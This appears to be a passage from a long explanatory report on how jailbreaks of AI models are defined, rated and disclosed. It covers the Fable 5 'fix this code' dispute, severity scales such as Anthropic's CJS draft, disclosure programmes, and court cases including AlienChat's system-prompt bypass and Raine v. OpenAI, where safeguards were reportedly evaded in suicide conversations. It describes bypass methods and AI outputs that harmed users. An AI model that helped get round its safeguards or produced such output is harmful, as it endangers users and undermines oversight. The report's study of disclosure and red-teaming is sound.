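Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically of low to moderate severity, because an attacker can't do much else with them. It worries most about universal ones, and said on June 30 that nobody had found one for Fable 5. FAR.AI's later tests found none either. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one with its method at more than $14,200. Anthropic sets no threshold like FAR.AI's 75% and refers only to "a wide range" or "an entire class" of harmful behaviours, so the two organizations could easily disagree about a prompt that works on half the requests in an area.

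The three kinds also combine two different things, breadth and harm. "Fix this code" might be very broad, working on almost any program, but fairly harmless if it finds only flaws that other models can find. Anthropic would call it minor, though the word doesn't convey how widely it works.

### Whether every filter counts

Under one view, a prompt is a jailbreak if it gets past any safeguard. Microsoft's security researchers use a definition close to this one. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that they define a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, with consequences that depend on what the safeguards were for. Under this first view, Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, because it refused one wording and accepted another. Under the other view, which Moussouris's argument implies, a prompt is a jailbreak only if the safeguard it gets past protects something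 the developer has good reason to withhold.

Anthropic's position falls between the two. It calls the technique a minor jailbreak. But it defines jailbreaks as unblocking behaviours that it seeks to prevent, and says that the margin includes many benign uses it would prefer to allow. Read strictly, this definition would exclude many of the jailbreaks it calls minor. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also questions the word, agreeing that the jailbreak was minor "if we insist on calling it that".

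The main attraction of counting every filter is that outsiders can apply the rule. They can see that a model refused one request and answered another, but not where the margin ends. If the margin didn't count, a developer could also dismiss any embarrassing report by claiming that whatever got out was only in the margin. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's classifiers are meant to stop, but this was too late to help anyone judge the Amazon report in June.

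But counting every filter would penalise developers for caution, since a developer that doubled its margin would create many more possible jailbreaks while making its model safer. It would also label programmers as jailbreakers for asking Fable 5 to fix code it had declined to review, which is a natural thing to try.

If "withheld output" means what the safeguards are meant to stop, as argued earlier, most of the patches probably don't count, because Anthropic lists fixing "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign use. It lists finding flaws that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use", which it expects to allow often but still blocks a large fraction of the time. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which it expects to block. The single demonstration of an exploit is therefore the best evidence that Amazon's researchers jailbroke the model. Anthropic replied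 that even Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, which shows that little harm was likely but not that the safeguard worked.

There is a reasonable case that this was a jailbreak, though a small one. The government and Anthropic most needed to agree on its size, but they had no shared way to measure it.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in a draft it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for "informational" findings, and the other four run from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine a finding's level.

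**Capability gain** (g) measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output that would have severe consequences if misused and that either matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds up experts. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.

**Breadth** (b) measures how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

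**Ease of weaponization** (w) is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it. Knowledge of hacking comes under capability gain, so a jailbreak could be easy for a novice to run and still give an expert nothing new.

**Discoverability** (d) is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is public, or so obvious that it might as well be, gets the maximum score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

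The calculation adds the scores, with one exception:

initial level = 0 if g = 0, and otherwise the band that contains g + b + w + d

Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor rather than adding a fixed amount. For example, if every point tripled the risk, a jailbreak with two more points than another would be nine times as risky. Without the exception, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could reach a high total just by being broad, easy and famous.

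Anthropic can set the final level above the initial one but not below it. It might raise the level if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix were likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another. The rule stops a company from lowering an inconvenient result after calculating it, but the company can still choose low scores in the first place, and a score of 0 for capability gain ends the calculation.

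Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in the widely used logging software Log4j. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is 0, and so is the jailbreak's level, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

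A rating therefore needs a date. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored 0 for capability gain in June 2026 and been rated informational. Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher. The draft wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have shown that the two sides needed to test what Fable 5 could do with the prompt that other models couldn't do without it.

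Publicity also affects a rating. The technique's discoverability rose sharply when Moussouris and the press published "fix this code", unless the prompt was already obvious, in which case it deserved the full discoverability score from the start. The score for capability gain would have made this difference irrelevant.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 and has asked for comments by December 21. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime. It describes the framework as "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that Anthropic was involved.

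The framework rates cyber jailbreaks on four factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Two factors measure severity and two measure likelihood.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (severity) | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope (severity) | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
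| Ease of deployment (likelihood) | A skilled person has to steer it throughout | A novice can use it, with little effort, to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery (likelihood) | Requires a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, and it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. This seems stricter than Anthropic's draft, in which a jailbreak with a small gain could still get points for being broad, easy and well known.

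Anthropic and the Forum also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with what human experts can do, whereas the Forum compares the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards. For a very capable model, the two tests should usually agree. But a jailbreak might restore everything that a weak model can do and still give attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools. The Forum gives 0 to anything that doesn't improve on those tools, so that jailbreak should presumably score 0.

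The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic might score 0 because attackers can already buy that service on the black market.

In *Quantifying the Unruly*, the security firm 0DIN describes another scale, which scores a jailbreak method on its severity, flexibility and real-world impact. All three systems draw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) also looks for lessons in two later systems, EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide what to do about it. These questions are separate from how severe a flaw is, which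 suggests that a jailbreak score alone won't determine whether a government should recall a model.

### Whether a score settles what counts

The severity scales mostly don't settle what counts as a jailbreak. A reviewer takes something that someone has already called a jailbreak and rates how much it matters, so the scales could be useful even if reviewers disagree about the word. For example, if Moussouris said that "fix this code" isn't a jailbreak and Anthropic rated it CJS-0, they would treat it in much the same way.

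The scale doesn't work as a definition of jailbreaking, because a prompt can score 0 and still be a jailbreak. A role-play prompt that gets the ending of *Jane Eyre* out of the endings model is clearly a jailbreak, but it would score 0 on any scale that starts with capability gain. A definition based on the scale would also depend on what other models were available, so a prompt that was a jailbreak in March would stop being one if a competitor released a better model in April.

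The moving baseline causes a more serious problem when several companies use it. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, but one model has very weak safeguards. An attacker can already get what he wants from that model, so jailbreaking any of the other three adds nothing and scores 0 for capability gain. That score is correct for this attacker, but if all four developers use it to decide what to fix, the three careful ones have little reason to repair anything until the fourth does. FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini give real grounds for this concern. A developer could avoid the problem by also recording what a jailbreak would unblock if no other model provided it.

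### Who decides the score

Amazon's finding got a quick response because the company could call the White House. Most people who find a jailbreak can only write to the developer. Mindgard, for example, got automated replies from OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that even established organisations have trouble when they report jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release and knows people at others. In its experience, the companies listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave and his co-authors add that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay for reports about chemical, biological,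 radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI would benefit if developers had to take outside testers more seriously, but the government's source made much the same complaint about Anthropic's response to Amazon.

Anthropic has answered part of the criticism. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which leaves Anthropic to decide whether a report qualifies.

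A published scale makes the decision easier to challenge. If a company gives a finding 0 for capability gain, the researcher who reported it can ask which existing tool does the same thing, and then try that tool. But she can't compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards unless the company gives her access to both. Anthropic has promised designated government partners access to new models and their safeguards before release, so those partners may be able to make that comparison. An independent researcher who disagrees with a score would still have to persuade the company that gave it.

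## How users, companies and courts use the word

When a company calls an unwanted answer a jailbreak, it puts some of the blame on the person who wrote the prompt. That person may call the same act research or a game. The choice of word can affect whether someone loses an account or gets paid. A Shanghai court relied partly on a claimed bypass when it convicted two app developers. Most of these disputes are about one or two of the five conditions for a jailbreak, usually whether a restriction existed, what means the person used, or what she intended.

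### What people who attack models call it

In December 2022 and January 2023, Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately got language models to misbehave, for *Summon a demon and bind it*. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers labelled passages in 1,603 minutes of recordings and built a general account from the labels, a method called grounded theory. This method suits an activity that nobody has described before, but it doesn't measure how common anything is.

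When asked what they called the activity, only two participants said "jailbreaking". Six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming" and four said "prompt injection". Others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". ChatGPT was only weeks old when the interviews began, so these counts don't show what people call it now.

Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming", a military term for playing the enemy to test your own side's defences. One participant defined it as getting a model to do "something that you want that its creators did not want", which could also serve as a rough definition of jailbreaking. The difference is mostly motive, since the researchers write that people can jailbreak a model with or without malice but that red teaming is never malicious.

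Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or out of concern about harm. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't have the technology under control. Some worked on professional red teams, and others hoped to get a job or attract an audience.

All of the participants said they meant no harm, but the researchers acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes. They also recruited from a community that shares its prompts openly, and a fraudster with a working prompt would probably keep it secret. The study is therefore good evidence that many people jailbreak models for harmless reasons, but not that nearly all do. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models.

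### Whether adults should be able to lift restrictions

A participant in Inie and colleagues' study asked who cares if a private chatbot writes something rude that only the user sees. He thought the trouble started when the output reached other people, for example through a bot that users could trick into insulting strangers on social media.

His remark suggests a broader argument for letting adults lift restrictions on lawful content. An adult who asks for explicit fiction or a crude joke has chosen to read it, and could legally buy something similar in a bookshop. If she reads it alone, the restriction protects nobody else. On this view, bypassing the restriction is more like adjusting a product she pays for than attacking it.

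Providers can reply that they are responsible for what their services produce. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, China's 2026 rules on human-like interaction services prohibit providers from generating obscene or pornographic content, and the prohibition makes no exception for users who ask for it. Even where the law is less strict, a provider often can't tell whether a user is an adult or whether the text will stay private. Private output can also hurt the person who reads it. Another participant in the study, who was testing a model as a counsellor, said the model had told him to kill himself.

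The reply is strongest where providers face legal penalties or can't check ages. It is weaker when an adult has proved her age and asks for something lawful, though a company may still decline to write it, just as a bookshop may decline to stock a book.

The two sides agree that the restriction exists but disagree about whether it is justified. If the endings model refuses to discuss a novel from 1847, a reader who tricks it into doing so has jailbroken it, even if the rule is silly. Using a setting that the developer gives adults to turn the rule off is not jailbreaking.

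### What providers forbid and what they pay for

A provider's usage policy lists unacceptable uses, and its terms of service make that policy binding. A company can close a violator's account or take legal action, according to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI's terms prohibit bypassing protective measures. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that company policies don't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. In August 2026, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that probing for harmful outputs still violates developers' usage policies.

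Schulhoff used to think of jailbreaking as tricking a model into violating a company's terms of service, but those terms cover far more than jailbreaks. OpenAI's also forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, so a 15-year-old without that consent breaks them even by asking about homework. Users can also be penalized for jailbreak attempts that fail. Researchers who tried to jailbreak Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, found that repeated failures led to account suspensions.

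Jailbreaking can be paid work when the company permits it. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) records that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Google's programme accepted "prompt attacks" but excluded jailbreaks, so whether Google would consider a report could depend on which term applied.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes in August 2026. Google says a disclosure programme isn't the right tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

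OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some weapons-related jailbreaks but require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 dispute. It doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

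### The New York Times and "hacking"

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, arguing that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said in the motion that producing the examples took tens of thousands of attempts and relied on deceptive prompts to exploit a bug (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024).

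In its reply that March, the newspaper said it had only needed to give the model the first few words or sentences of an article, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The newspaper accused OpenAI of treating detecting the copying as the wrongdoing.

"Hacking" normally suggests a crime, but Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law. OpenAI complained about deceptive prompts and violations of its terms of use, which is much closer to an accusation of jailbreaking.

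The main dispute is over how the output was obtained. Suppose a reader gives the endings model the first sentence of the last chapter of *Jane Eyre* and asks it to continue. If the model refuses a plain request for the chapter but continues from the sentence, she has jailbroken it, even if her prompt was simple. If it would also have recited the chapter on a plain request, she has found a gap in the safeguard. The Times's description of its prompts doesn't show which of these happened, and neither does OpenAI's reference to a "bug", because a model can repeat its training data whether or not a safeguard is supposed to stop it.

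The number of attempts affects the result more than the method does. If an article appears only once in 10,000 tries, few ordinary users will ever see it, which could matter when a court considers how much the copying harmed the newspaper. But repeated prompting can't put an article into the weights. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that OpenAI attributed the near-copies to unintended "regurgitation" of data as well as to hallucination. Even if the Times jailbroke the model, its examples could still be evidence of what the model had memorised.

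### Circumvention as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, who was 16, took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In its answer that November, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI denied responsibility and said the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

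OpenAI argued that the teenager had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, discussing suicide with it and bypassing its protective measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers also said the model had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

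According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also says that OpenAI rushed the model, GPT-4o, to market. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the parents' lawyers say they expect to present evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release.

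OpenAI says the teenager knew about the safeguards and deliberately got round them, which would meet the usual conditions for a jailbreak. His family says the product did what OpenAI had designed it to do, which would mean there was little to get round. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either account against them.

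Proving a jailbreak wouldn't by itself clear OpenAI of responsibility. People had been sharing jailbreaks online since ChatGPT's release in 2022, so the company could expect some users, including teenagers, to try to get past its safeguards. Either side could also cite the 100 referrals, which suggest that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and still continued the conversations. How much a user's conduct reduces a company's liability depends on product liability law, not on the definition of a jailbreak.

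### Whether a refusal is a lock

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2024, researchers and their supporters asked for an exemption to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output, because they feared bypassing a model's safeguards might break this law.

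In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption for researchers. It reasoned that their prompts probably didn't fall under section 1201, so they didn't need an exemption. The Librarian of Congress adopted the Office's recommendations in full that October.

A measure counts under section 1201 only if it requires some information, process or treatment before it gives access to a work. A password does this, but the Office concluded that filters, system prompts and safety training don't, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through them in the ordinary way. Someone who hacked the login system of the bookshop's app would be bypassing such a measure. A customer who signs in properly and asks for a story about a talkative librarian would not be, because they get access the same way as every other customer.

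The Office added that even if these safeguards were locks, a jailbreak prompt probably wouldn't circumvent them in the legal sense. Such a prompt may defeat their purpose, but the Office saw no evidence that the system processed it differently from any other prompt. The closest case to circumvention was an attack that adds seemingly random text to a request, and the Office doubted that even this bypassed the training any more than clever wording does. It also said that jailbreak prompts are "not analogous" to jailbreaking a phone.

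The dispute was over methods, but the Office didn't distinguish between the narrow and broad senses of "jailbreak". It thought that fine-tuning a model until it stopped refusing probably wasn't circumvention either. One reason was Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless training data can accidentally weaken refusals, which makes it hard to regard safety training as a lock.

The restriction was also in doubt. The Office noted that filters miss some unwanted content and that people disagree about what is unwanted, so the line between allowed and forbidden prompts is unclear. A model can still have restrictions, but their limits are hard to define precisely enough for this statute.

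The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "good news" for researchers. But the decision covers only section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog, for *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the decision wasn't a statement about the policy behind the research. A researcher whose prompts are lawful under section 1201 can still lose her account for breaking the provider's terms. The Office found that the real obstacle to the research was the companies' control of their own services.

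### Safe harbours for research

Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for this in March 2024, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. A university or non-profit could decide who qualified, so companies couldn't favour the researchers they liked. Or a company could give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal.

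Losing an account matters because a researcher may need it for other work. According to Longpre and colleagues, the risk of losing access leads some people to choose safer topics or to share their findings only with friends. The Copyright Office found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201, but it found some evidence that suspensions and usage limits hindered researchers.

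On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbour that organisations can adopt. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, give it a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service, and take no legal action over it. This covers much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. But it applies only to systems the organisation owns or controls, and only to research reported while its programme is active. If the bookshop adopted it but the developer of the endings model didn't, a researcher testing the reading app would have no promise from the developer.

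The main developers may not apply a published standard to jailbreaks. More than six months after the standard's publication, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that safe-harbour protections "may not clearly apply" to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their security channels.

These protections depend on intent. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research defines good faith as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Longpre and colleagues extend this definition to AI safety. Many participants in Inie and colleagues' study might not meet it. Someone who gets a model to explain how to raise the dead, and posts the result because it is funny, means no harm but isn't doing research. If she then notices a serious flaw and reports it, she may have to show that she was testing the model from the start.

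### The AlienChat prosecution

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app built on an overseas language model. Police detained its developers in April 2024, when it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the trial court found obscene material in 3,618 (29%) of 12,495 chats sampled from 150 paying users. In September 2025, according to China Daily, the court sentenced one person to four years in prison and another to 18 months for profiting from the production of obscene content.

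The court found that the app's developers had written and changed system prompts to "bypass the ethical constraints" of the model. It said this had trained the app to produce obscene content continuously, though a system prompt changes the model's context, not its weights. If the prompts did defeat a hard rule set by the model's developer, this was a jailbreak in the narrow sense, carried out by the app's developers rather than its users.

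A lawyer for one of the developers, Wang, told the South China Morning Post that his client had not intended to create a pornographic chatbot. The appeal therefore contests the developers' intent, and probably also the means they used. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on technical issues. In May 2026, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) still described the developers as convicted.

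An expert could test the claimed bypass by sending the same user messages to the model with and without the developers' system prompt. If the model wrote obscene replies only with the prompt, that would support the trial court. If it wrote them about as often without the prompt, the model's developer had either allowed such content or failed to stop it, and the prompt bypassed very little. The 29% figure can't distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't measure how much the users steered the chats.

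Even then, the developers might still be guilty, since the offence is producing obscene material for profit, not bypassing a company's safeguards. The claimed bypass matters mainly as evidence that they knew what the app would write. The OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026) describes a later case in Zhejiang province, in which a former game programmer, Zheng, had a team that modified an image and video model to bypass its safety controls and sold the results. If they changed the weights, the title uses "jailbroken" in its broad sense, but the charge of producing and distributing illegal content would be the same if they had used only prompts.
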